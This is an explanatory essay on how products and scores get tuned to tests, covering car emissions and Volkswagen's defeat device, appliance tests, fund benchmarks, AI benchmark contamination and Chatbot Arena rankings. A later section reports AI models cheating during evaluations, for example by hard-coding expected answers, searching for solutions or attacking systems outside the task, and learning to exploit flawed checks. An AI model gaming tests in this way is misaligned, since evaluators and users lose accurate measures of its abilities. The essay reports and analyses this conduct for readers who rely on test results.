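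For example, suppose honest compliance would have added €800 to the price of a car and saved its owner €500 in fuel, while gaming the test adds €100 to the price and saves no fuel. Compared with before the target, the buyer is €300 worse off with the honest car and €100 worse off with the gamed one. Even if the false figure leads the buyer to choose a less suitable car, at a cost of €50, the buyer is still €150 better off than with the honest car.

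The result holds only if the target is strict enough to force carmakers to adopt technology that costs buyers more than it saves them. If the technology in the example had saved €900 in fuel, buyers would have lost from the gaming. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, fitted to the European market, the harm from misguided choices was about a tenth of the price effect for a significant range of assumptions. Nobody has observed what cars would have cost if every maker had been honest.

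Everyone affected by the extra emissions loses, whether or not they bought a car. Governments that tax cars by their official CO2 figure also lose revenue. Honest carmakers come under pressure too, since Reynaert and Sallee estimate that an emissions policy roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all the others are honest. When a label comes with no target, gaming doesn't save the maker any compliance costs, so buyers don't get a discount from those savings to make up for the bad information.

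### The American correction of 1986

American mileage stickers also used to overstate the mileage drivers got. Until 1986 they showed the rounded test result. Drivers kept reporting lower mileage, so the EPA measured the shortfall and began to multiply every city result by 0.9 and every highway result by 0.78, as Sallee and Slemrod explain. A car that reached 40 mpg in the highway test was then labeled 31 mpg for highway driving.

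The correction made the average sticker more accurate but left makers with much the same incentive to tune cars for the test. Suppose two cars both get 40 mpg in the highway test and 31.2 on the road, and one maker tunes its car to get 44 in the test, with no change on the road. The correction lowers the stickers from 40 and 44 to 31 and 34, so the tuned car still looks about 10 percent better. If many makers did this and the EPA responded by lowering the factor for everyone, the honest maker's sticker would end up below its car's real mileage.

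Carmakers may print a lower fuel-economy figure than the test gives them, and a few do, perhaps to avoid disappointing customers. In 2008 the EPA adopted a procedure that accounts for faster driving, air conditioning and cold weather, so a car now has to do well in more of the conditions drivers meet. The EU is considering correcting each manufacturer's figures with data from its cars' fuel meters. A manufacturer that improved only its test results would then face a larger correction, but the correction would also reflect how its customers drive.

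### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected when they were being tested. It used signals such as speed and the position of the steering wheel to work out when the car was on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software ran the car's nitrogen oxide controls at full strength during the test and cut them back on the road, where emissions of these harmful pollutants rose to as much as 40 times the US limit, according to the American environmental group NRDC (*Does VW "Cheatergate" Testing Issue Apply to Some of Our Televisions, Too?*).

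US law already banned "defeat devices" like this one. Volkswagen hid the software from regulators while certifying that its cars met the rules, which made this fraud rather than gaming. The company pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. The deception got Volkswagen a certificate to sell the cars, which it then advertised as "clean diesel". The mileage sticker gave no figure for nitrogen oxides.

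Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the problem by driving three diesel cars with portable instruments on board, in a study for the ICCT published in 2014. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit, while the BMW mostly stayed within it, which suggested that a diesel could meet the limit outside a laboratory.

Other cases were less clear because the law allowed carmakers to weaken emission controls in some circumstances to protect the engine. Several did so in cold weather and gave this as their reason. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that Volkswagen software that kept the controls fully effective only between 15 and 33°C was also a defeat device, and unlawful in most circumstances. Such software doesn't need to detect the test, because the test room is always warm enough for the controls to work fully.

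### The refrigerator's hot, closed room

The US energy test for refrigerators took place at 90°F with the doors shut, using the extra heat to simulate the effect of opening them. In 2006 Consumers Union (2010), the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, found that some LG refrigerators used sensors to detect these conditions and then turned off a heater in the door seal, which reduced electricity use. Kitchens are seldom that hot, so owners rarely got the saving, but it counted toward the energy label and Energy Star certification. The Department of Energy later changed the test procedure to require that refrigerators work the same way during the test as at typical temperatures.

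Two years later, Consumers Union found manufacturers exploiting the wording of the rules, which let them test with the ice maker off. In older designs the ice sat in the freezer, so turning off the ice maker only stopped the mechanism. In newer models with the ice in the refrigerator compartment, some makers also shut off the cold air to it. Doing that at home would melt the ice and leave a puddle on the floor. The department removed 10 LG models and 10 Kenmore models made by LG from Energy Star. LG sued, arguing that the department should have set a standard for the whole industry instead of acting against one company, but a court upheld the decision in January 2010, according to Consumer Reports' *Choice magazine finds energy-use issues with some LG refrigerators* (2010).

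In a similar case in Australia, LG's label for one refrigerator claimed 738 kWh a year, but the consumer group CHOICE measured 876, Avenell reported in a trade magazine. The label reflected an energy-saving mode that came on under certain conditions, including those of the test. LG offered buyers A$331.20 each, the cost of the extra 138 kWh a year for 12 years. The official investigation found a smaller difference, about 10 percent, according to Algar. CHOICE's *LG fridges* concedes that the mode could save energy while the owners were on holiday, though it also caused large temperature swings in the freezer.

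That concession matters because a mode with a real use is hard to classify. A definition quoted in ECOS's *Addressing circumvention of ecodesign and energy label requirements* (2018) covers any part that makes test results unrepresentative of how an appliance behaves in use "under comparable conditions". The American refrigerator might have fallen outside this definition because it would presumably also have turned off the heater in a closed kitchen at 90°F, although almost nobody has such a kitchen.

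### The EU's rule on circumvention

Volkswagen's fraud prompted an EU project to look for similar behavior in appliances. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the project tested 24 models and found some form of circumvention in six. The project was following up on suspect cases, so these figures don't show how common the practice is. In most of the six, the manufacturer had preset the product for the test or someone changed it by hand, sometimes because the manufacturer had instructed laboratories to prepare it in a special way. These products did not detect the test themselves.

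An earlier EU rule for televisions and other displays, *Circumvention and software updates*, banned only products that could detect a test and react automatically. Article 40 of the EU's 2024 ecodesign regulation is broader. It bans products designed to change their behavior under test to get a better result, including products that the manufacturer has preset to do so. It also bans special test instructions with the same purpose.

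Even this rule may not cover a product that responds to the same signal in the test and in normal use. Some LG and Samsung televisions dimmed the screen when the picture changed quickly, and the official US test clip had unusually short scenes. In one LG set, the feature cut power by 58 percent during the clip but by only 13 percent during more typical material, according to NRDC's *TVs May Be Consuming $1.2 Billion More Energy Than Expected*. NRDC suspected that the companies were exploiting the clip but acknowledged that this might be legal. MESA reported that LG denied exploiting the clip and said it had followed "both the letter and spirit" of the test.

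### Finding out which it is

Fuel meters and saliva samples can show that a product does worse in use than in the test, but not why. A tester can check for tuning by changing one condition at a time while keeping the rest of the test the same. NRDC did this with the television by replacing the official clip with one that had longer scenes. If performance worsens steadily as a condition moves away from the official one, the maker has probably tuned the product to the test, or the test happens to suit it. Design documents may be the only way to tell which.

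Exploited tolerances show up in test records. An investigator needs both the measured and declared results, along with details such as the tires and the battery's charge. One car with declared emissions 4 percent below the measurement proves little, but if nearly all of a manufacturer's cars are close to the 4 percent limit, the manufacturer is using the tolerance to lower its declared emissions.

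A tester can catch a product that detects the test by changing a condition that reveals the test but should barely affect performance, such as by turning the steering wheel or opening the refrigerator door once. A sudden jump in the result is suspicious, and researchers look for similar jumps in AI models that may recognize when someone is testing them. But ordinary thermostats and engine controls also switch at set points, so testers who find a jump usually have to inspect the software or get an explanation from the maker. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year after the West Virginia study. It admitted that its software detected the test in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels without a better explanation.

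## AI models trained toward the benchmarks they report

An AI developer that wants a better benchmark score can change the model's training data. Most benchmarks are files of questions that anyone can download, so the test questions can end up in that data.

Developers often train models on benchmark questions by accident, because the training data includes trillions of words from websites, research papers and software repositories, and benchmark questions appear in all of them. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can work out 60 percent of a benchmark's questions, but a fifth of the questions were in its training data and it gets 95 percent of those right from memory. Its score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95, or 67 percent, which is seven points higher than it would be without contamination, even though the model is no better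 at anything else.

The copies may use different words. For example, "A shop sells 12 eggs for $3. What do 20 eggs cost?" can become "A dozen eggs cost three dollars. How much will Maria pay for 20?" Developers increasingly use AI models to rewrite text into new training material, which can produce many such copies.

Developers can also train on practice material that resembles the test. Many benchmarks come with separate training questions for this purpose. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model that a German consortium built with government funding. Its training data included paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. The developers of two other open models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, had done something similar.

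Developers also use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to keep. The Soofi team discarded a final training stage of about 300 billion tokens because it brought no clear improvement on benchmarks. That was sensible, but luck can inflate the chosen version's score. If ten versions of a model each have a 40 percent chance of answering each of 198 questions correctly, the best of them will typically score about 45 percent, then about 40 percent on a new test. Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right, so luck usually adds less than this.

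### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for the benchmark's questions. A program might take every run of 13 words in a question and check whether it occurs in the data. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches public collections of training data for overlapping text. It flags 28.4 percent of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in one large web collection and 13.2 percent in an older one. A match shows that a question was in the data, but not that any model memorized it.

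Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorization in the models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes such a check on a benchmark of software repairs taken from public code. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce human programmers' original bug fixes, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

Searches for matching text miss most reworded test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions in the public training data of Olmo 3. They used software to find the training passages closest in meaning to the test questions, then had an AI model judge whether each pair posed the same problem. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test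 question.

By that standard, every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate in the data, as did 76 percent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The Olmo team had already filtered its data for benchmark questions. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the filters that several developers have described, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

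These shares depend on how reliable the AI judge was. In a sample that people checked by hand, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of the pairs that were not duplicates. At that rate, a problem with 100 candidate matches would almost always get at least one false match. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on that second check. The MBPP result is more reliable because the judge accepted about 40 percent of the closest matches, far too many to be mostly errors.

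The search also turned up word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo's training sets. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

### Writing new questions for an old test

Another way to detect contamination is to write a new test that closely matches the original. Researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school math problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) presents their test, GSM1k, which has about 1,200 new problems that people wrote without help from AI and matched to the originals in difficulty.

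A model that has simply learned arithmetic should score about the same on GSM8K and the new test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new test, a larger gap than chance would explain with more than a thousand questions in each. Models that predicted GSM8K's text more accurately, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to have larger gaps. But this accounted for only about a third of the variation between models, so training on similar practice problems and choosing model versions by their benchmark scores may also have contributed. The strongest models of the time had little or no gap, and even those with the largest gaps could solve many of the new problems.

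Writing a twin is expensive, and sorting existing questions by date is cheaper. A model can't have been trained on a contest problem that appeared after its training ended. In 2024, LiveCodeBench compared older and newer problems and found that DeepSeek's models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onward. A drop like this suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because newer problems may be harder. The way people turn source material into questions can also create or hide a drop.

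A model's rank on older public tests can also differ from its rank on a test that is less likely to have leaked. HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, while the authors of LBPP wrote new programming problems to avoid contamination. Droste and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

| Test | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 72.2 | 67.1 |
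| MBPP | 70.2 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| LBPP | 31.0 | 38.1 | 32.4 |

Soofi S leads on both older tests and comes last on LBPP. Contamination or heavy training toward the older tests would produce this pattern, but LBPP is also harder, and it has fewer than 200 problems, so chance could explain much of the difference.

### What a model learns from copies

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how much training on copies of some problems helps with others. They split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies of the problems or reworked versions of them. Then they tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark, which was HumanEval for MBPP and a set of detective puzzles for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

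| Training material | Practiced half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, no extra training | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, reworked versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MuSR, no extra training | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, reworked versions | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |

Training on exact copies of the MBPP problems mostly helped the model with those same problems. Training on reworked versions raised its scores on problems it had not been trained on and on HumanEval, so the model seems to have become better at writing short programs. These scores are uncertain by several points.

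With MuSR, either kind of copy raised Olmo's score by about 20 points on both halves but did not improve it on the detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because Olmo got better at MuSR puzzles in general but not at a similar kind of reasoning elsewhere. The evidence that the gains did not carry over is weak, since the detective puzzles were so hard for Olmo that it was close to guessing before and after. On ZebraLogic, reworked versions barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones made Olmo worse.

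Test material was more concentrated in the training data for these experiments than it would be if it had got in by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated that about 4 in 10,000 of Olmo's training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and used that rate in a second experiment. They trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four reworked versions of each MuSR puzzle chosen for training. By the end, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the puzzles left out of training than models trained on clean data. For Olmo, more than half of that gap came from a drop in the clean-data model's score late in training.

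The rate was realistic for each puzzle, but copies of all 125 puzzles together made up 5 percent of the training examples, which is a lot for one benchmark. The researchers found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's real data. The experiment therefore shows how this much contamination can affect a score, but not how much contamination has raised the scores developers publish.

### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

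GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The Soofi team originally reported a score of 43.4 percent for Soofi S, almost 10 points above Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. The team attributed such gains mainly to a late training phase with a lot of reasoning material.

In a revision dated July 22, 2026, Droste and colleagues disclosed that the training data had contained reworded GPQA Diamond questions. They had meant to use only the training questions from each benchmark, but GPQA has no separate training questions, and its test questions are in a file labeled "train". Their software apparently included the test questions because it selected files by name. The problem affected four benchmarks in all. The practice material from all 25 benchmarks made up only about 0.05 percent of the data for that phase of training.

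The model's GPQA score had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, or from 64 correct answers to 86. The team had not recognized the jump as a warning. Some of the 22 extra correct answers may reflect real improvement, but the team would have to repeat the training without the reworded questions to find out how many.

The team withdrew the affected scores, published a corrected dataset and described the incident in both the dataset's and the model's documentation. It now checks each file against the benchmark's original publication and searches the final training data for overlapping text. The check against the original publication is probably more important, because the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested missed nearly all reworded questions.

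The Soofi team had published its training data, so anyone could search it for GPQA questions. If the team had published only the model and its score, outsiders would have had little reason to be suspicious, because 43.4 percent is far below the best models' scores of about 95 percent, as reported in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Spiesberger and colleagues warn against assuming that an open model is unusually contaminated, because that assumption would give developers a reason to hide their data.

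### Cursor's code in Grok 4.5

Cursor makes a programming tool, and it wrote and runs its own benchmark, CursorBench. According to Epoch AI, the tasks come from people's real sessions with the tool. In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, a model they had trained together, and Cursor published the model's CursorBench score.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* left CursorBench out of the launch results because, according to a footnote, an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code had accidentally entered the training data and given the model an advantage. handyai's *Model Drop* (2026) noted that SpaceXAI published no model report at launch, so buyers had to learn about the contamination from the footnote.

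The score does appear on the public CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, with an asterisk and a similar explanation. Cursor says the exact effect on the score is unclear. Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 66.7 percent at their high settings, where Grok cost $1.51 per task and Opus cost $3.91.

A model that has seen a program's code before may find the right file more quickly. If the snapshot already contained the change a task requires, the model may also have seen the answer. Cursor disclosed only that the code was in the training set, though the handyai newsletter wrote that the set had "memorized the answers".

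Readers can't correct the score from an asterisk, because it doesn't show how many points the snapshot added. Grok 4.5's best result, now tied for sixth place, would fall to 12th if the snapshot added three points at every setting, but only to eighth if it added half a point.

Cursor said it had removed the code from the data for future models, and it later replaced the tasks. The CursorBench 4.0 leaderboard does not include Grok 4.5 but lists a successor, Grok 4.6, which scored 40.4 percent at its high setting. Claude Opus 5, which had tied Grok 4.5 on the old test, scored 44.7 percent. The gap would fit an inflated score on the old test, but it could also be due to the changes in the model and the tasks.

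### When practice is a good defense

A model also gets better at a useful task by practicing it. One of the MBPP problems with a duplicate in Olmo's data is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Most Python programmers learn to do this at some point, and a developer that removed every such example to protect the test would end up with a worse model. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of data from people using Cursor, which is practice for the kind of work that CursorBench measures and should benefit programmers who use Cursor.

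Spiesberger and colleagues accept part of this argument. A developer may try to cover every common task in training instead of relying on the model to handle unfamiliar ones, and such a model could be very useful even if its abilities don't extend far beyond those tasks. The researchers conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but they don't call them illusory.

The defense works when the improvement extends to new questions and the reader's own tasks are like those in the test. Say practice raises a model's score on a coding benchmark from 60 to 75 percent. A company that does similar work might see its own success rate rise from 60 to 72 percent, four fifths of the reported gain. A bank with millions of lines of code in an old programming language might see a rise from 60 to 62 percent, less than a seventh of the reported gain.

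The argument is weaker for GPQA Diamond. Hardly anyone needs answers to its 198 questions, and people read the score as a sign of how well a model reasons about science in general. If training helps only with GPQA's style of question, the higher score misleads them. Memorized answers are useless even when a benchmark tests a useful task.

Comparisons can also be unfair when one developer has trained its model on a type of task and another hasn't, because the first model may look more capable when it is only better prepared. In 2024 the computer scientists Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt argued that this could explain why some families of models seem better than others. They proposed giving every model the same training on the task before testing it, which makes the underlying models easier to compare. But a buyer who will use a model as sold may care more about how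 it performs without the extra training.

### When the model exploits the test

A model can also raise its own score by cheating during the test, even if the developer did nothing to prepare it for that benchmark. If a programming task has ten automatic checks, the model can write a program that just prints the ten expected answers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task.

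A tester can find traces of cheating in the record of what the model did and reject the result. AISI does this by hand for the evaluations it publishes, though it warns that stronger models may hide their cheating better. But if a model was trained for the test, its record shows ordinary, correct work, and the tester needs new questions to find out how far the skill extends.

Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives the estimate as either 11 hours or far more. The problem may be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report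 that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

If a developer rewards a model whenever its program passes automatic checks, the model may learn to exploit a flaw in the checks instead of solving the problem. The developer may not have intended this, but if it notices and leaves the flaw in place because the score went up, it is gaming the benchmark.

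## Choosing which results and comparisons to report

A firm can also choose which of its honest results to publish, or what to compare them with, without changing the product or the test.

### Funds that choose an easy index

An American mutual fund has to show its past returns next to those of a market index, so investors can see whether its managers did better than a simple basket of shares. The fund chooses the index. Suppose small companies' shares, which are riskier, returned 9 percent a year while large companies' shares returned 7 percent. A small-company fund that returned 8 percent did worse than small companies' shares overall, but if it reports against a large-company index, it seems to have beaten the market by one percentage point.

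In *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, Sensoy (2009) found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US stock funds chose a benchmark index that did not match their style (the size of the companies they bought and whether they favored cheap or fast-growing ones). Funds that did well against their chosen index later attracted more money, even after Sensoy accounted for performance measures that fit their style better.

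In *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2019) compared the shares each fund held with the shares in various indices. By their measure, 26 percent of funds had a serious mismatch in the average month. These funds beat the index they had named by 0.66 percentage points a year but trailed the best-matching one by 0.84, so the choice of index improved their relative performance by 1.5 points a year. The best-matching index usually returned more because it was riskier. Investors seem to have partly allowed for this, since a point of overstated performance drew as much new money as 0.54 points of real performance.

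Identifying which funds are mismatched is harder than estimating how many are. On the same data, Sensoy's method flagged 23 percent of funds as mismatched and the newer method flagged 26 percent. But only about 22 percent of the funds flagged by either method were flagged by both.

A fund can also choose a mismatched index for innocent reasons. Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic (2019), in *Benchmark-adjusted performance of US equity mutual funds*, studied 1,281 funds that all reported against the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The index was a poor fit for 64 percent of them, including funds that specialized in small companies or energy. But the S&P 500 is the index investors know best, and a fund could choose it for that reason alone.

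When Mateus and colleagues substituted better-matched indices, about 30 percent of the funds in the top quarter of the ranking dropped out of it, and nearly 30 percent of the bottom quarter moved up. Almost any change of benchmark will reorder a ranking, so this doesn't show that the top funds had gamed anything. It is more telling that funds looked better against the S&P 500 in 61 percent of cases, although the average advantage was only 0.23 percentage points and was negative in some periods.

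A whole industry can appear to beat the market if most of its funds compare themselves with the same easily beaten index. *Credit Where It's Not Due* reports that active bond funds outperformed their chosen indices by 3 percent over three years, and that the choice of index explains all of the outperformance. Many of these funds use one popular bond index, and the indices they choose tend to carry less risk than the funds do. The funds underperformed indices that matched them better.

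### Changing the index afterwards

A fund that names its index in advance risks doing worse than the index. If it can change the index once the returns are known, it may be able to choose one it has already beaten. Suppose a fund turned $10,000 into $15,000 over five years, while its index would have produced $15,200. If the fund switches to an index that would have produced $14,900, its next prospectus can show it $100 ahead over those five years instead of $200 behind.

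US rules let a mutual fund change the index it compared its returns with, as long as it kept showing the old one for a year after the change. Mullally and Rossi (2025), in *Moving the Goalposts?*, collected the indices by hand from funds' prospectuses and found that funds added indices with lower past returns and dropped ones with higher past returns. *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, their post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Between 2006 and 2018, 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their indices at least once, averaging 2.27 changes each. The indices they added had returned 0.83 percent less than the existing ones over the previous year, 2.39 percent less over five years and 4.81 percent less over ten.

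Funds that charged high fees, sold through brokers or had performed badly were more likely to make such a change. Over the next five years, funds that changed their index took in $70 million more than funds that didn't. Mullally and Rossi conclude that the changes fooled investors. The flows alone can't prove this, since a fund that changes its index may also be changing its strategy or marketing. But if funds were making honest corrections, they should have added indices that suited them better. The gap in past returns was even larger when Mullally and Rossi compared the added indices with the ones that best matched each fund's investments.

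Other evidence suggests that many benchmark changes are corrections. In *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, Chen, Evans and Sun (2025) found that the share of fund assets held by funds with a mismatched index fell from 45 percent in 2008 to 27 percent in 2020, mainly because specialized funds switched to indices that fitted them. They attribute this to investors learning to check for mismatches, pressure from institutions and competition between funds. Among funds with broad strategies, a mismatch was not associated with flattering results.

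The two studies seem to have counted different things. According to Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarizes finance research, Chen and colleagues studied 662 changes among 3,706 funds, while Mullally and Rossi's averages imply about 2,400 changes among fewer funds. A prospectus can list several indices, and Mullally and Rossi examined every one a fund added or dropped. A fund could well move its main index closer to its strategy and still add a second one that it had beaten.

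The SEC has since narrowed the choice by requiring funds to show an index that represents the whole domestic or international market for shares or for bonds. Indices of the same market have similar returns, so a fund gains little by swapping one for another. But the whole market is a poor match for a fund that buys only small companies, and funds may still add a narrower index of their choice.

### The best of several results

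When an AI developer tests several versions of a model and publishes the best score, part of that score is luck. The size of that part depends on how many versions the developer tested and how precise the test is.

Suppose each result varies by chance around the same true value, following a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The table shows how far the best of *N* results lies above the true value on average, first in terms of *s* and then for *s* = 10 rating points.

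| Versions tested | Expected gain | Gain if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 20 |
| 100 | 2.51*s* | 25 |

The first few extra versions add the most. Going from one version to ten adds 15 points, but going from 27 to 100 adds only five. A more precise test reduces the gain in every row, because the gain is proportional to *s*.

In practice the versions also differ in quality. If their true values have standard deviation *t*, the observed results have standard deviation √(*s*² + *t*²), and on average *t*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of the winner's lead is real. With *s* and *t* both equal to 10, the best of 27 versions will lead the average by about 28 points, of which 14 are real and 14 are luck. Choosing the best version is then good engineering, and the developer goes wrong only if it publishes the score it used to choose the winner instead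 of testing the winner again.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena was for years the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Visitors to the website type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings using a 1952 formula that gives each model a strength π and sets the probability that model A beats model B at π_A/(π_A + π_B). On the published scale, a model rated 20 points above another should win about 53 percent of their contests, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent.

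In April 2025 researchers at several universities and at Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the site, argued that the ranking favored a few large companies. From January to March 2025 they had collected random contests and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, all tested shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's separate ranking for images. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are estimates, because models can be wrong about who made them, and Meta's may not be typical, because the period coincided with a major launch.

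With 27 versions and *s* = 10, luck alone would add about 20 points. The researchers' simulation gave larger gains, but their paper describes it inconsistently, with a gain of roughly 100 points for ten versions in one passage and roughly 50 points for 20 versions in another. The gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ from each other, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the real ones differ.

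The researchers also entered the same small Cohere model twice on the live site, under different names and without telling the operator. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a developer that could withdraw the lower score would have ranked above those four models without improving its own. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred the first version.

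When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a rating of 1,417, which put it second on LMArena's leaderboard, but that rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. This was worse than picking a lucky version, because the model people could download was a different one, and it ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had disclosed the difference in small print. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer, and it changed its own policy to require results that others could reproduce.

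### Unequal access to the questions

Private testing also gave developers more data. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt that visitors send to it, so having more versions on the site meant receiving more prompts. The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 percent. The site also showed some developers' models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of contests, compared with 3.3 percent for one from the small company Reka.

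Old prompts help because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent were repeated word for word in January. To test how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. They then gave each copy 500 difficult prompts from the site and had another AI model judge the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They also tested each copy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

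| Arena data in the mixture | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's Arena win rate more than doubled while its score on the MMLU exam fell slightly. The researchers took this as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. MMLU is a weak check on that, because a model is unlikely to learn more law or chemistry by practicing on chat prompts. A test with a different set of chat users would have been more informative. The experiment shows what a developer could do with the data, but the researchers had no evidence of what Google or OpenAI had done with theirs.

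Retiring models can also distort the rankings, because the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but left the site in 2023 keeps a rating from when few prompts were in Russian, and its old results still affect the ratings of the models it competed against. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The site listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found 205 more that had almost stopped appearing in contests. Of the models with downloadable weights, 87.8 percent had left, compared with 80 percent of closed models.

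### The operator's reply

LMArena rejected much of this. It said it had publicly described its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that a developer who chose to submit fewer versions was not treated unfairly. It also said it published a score only for the model a developer released, and that the simulation treated the top-scoring version as lucky when it might actually be the best.

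Both sides are partly right on that last point. The experiment with identical copies shows that luck can move a model several places, and the one with different versions shows that real differences matter too. But "better" here means only that Arena visitors prefer a version. If they like long, cheerful answers, testing 27 versions and choosing the top scorer tends to select for length and cheerfulness.

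The researchers asked LMArena to keep the score of every tested version public and to cap the number of private versions per developer. LMArena did neither, but when a developer had tested many versions before release, it began marking the released model's rating as provisional until the model had gathered enough new votes. New votes reduce the effect of luck. If a version was chosen on 3,000 votes and then collects 9,000 more, only a quarter of its lucky lead remains in the combined rating, so a 20-point lead would shrink to five. But new votes don't correct the rating of a model that a developer has fitted to the tastes of the site's visitors.

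### Which benchmarks make the announcement

Chatbot Arena at least ranks every model by the same votes. In a launch announcement, the developer decides which tests appear at all.

Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each has an even chance of coming out ahead on any of 20 benchmarks. If the first model's developer runs all 20 but reports only eight, it has about an 87 percent chance of finding eight on which its model leads. Its announcement would then show the model beating an equally good rival on every benchmark reported.

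*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. It covers 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond and the mathematics contest AIME 2025, were common enough to compare many models. Different developers also described the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities.

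Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work "less as standardized measurement tools and more as flexible narrative devices". The numbers fit that conclusion, but they also fit more ordinary explanations. Some of the releases were models that make images, audio or video, to which a mathematics contest does not apply. Developers also drop a benchmark when every new model scores close to 100 percent, and a replacement that came out in November had little time to spread. Distinguishing these explanations from selective reporting would require the results that developers obtained but left out. The coarse test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant sign of strategic reporting.

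Baack and colleagues studied press releases and company blogs, not model reports, which are often much longer and may include results that the announcement omits. Someone who reads the model report may therefore get a fuller picture than the study's figures suggest. But most buyers and journalists see the announcement first, and for 27 of the 139 releases, the announcement included no benchmarks.

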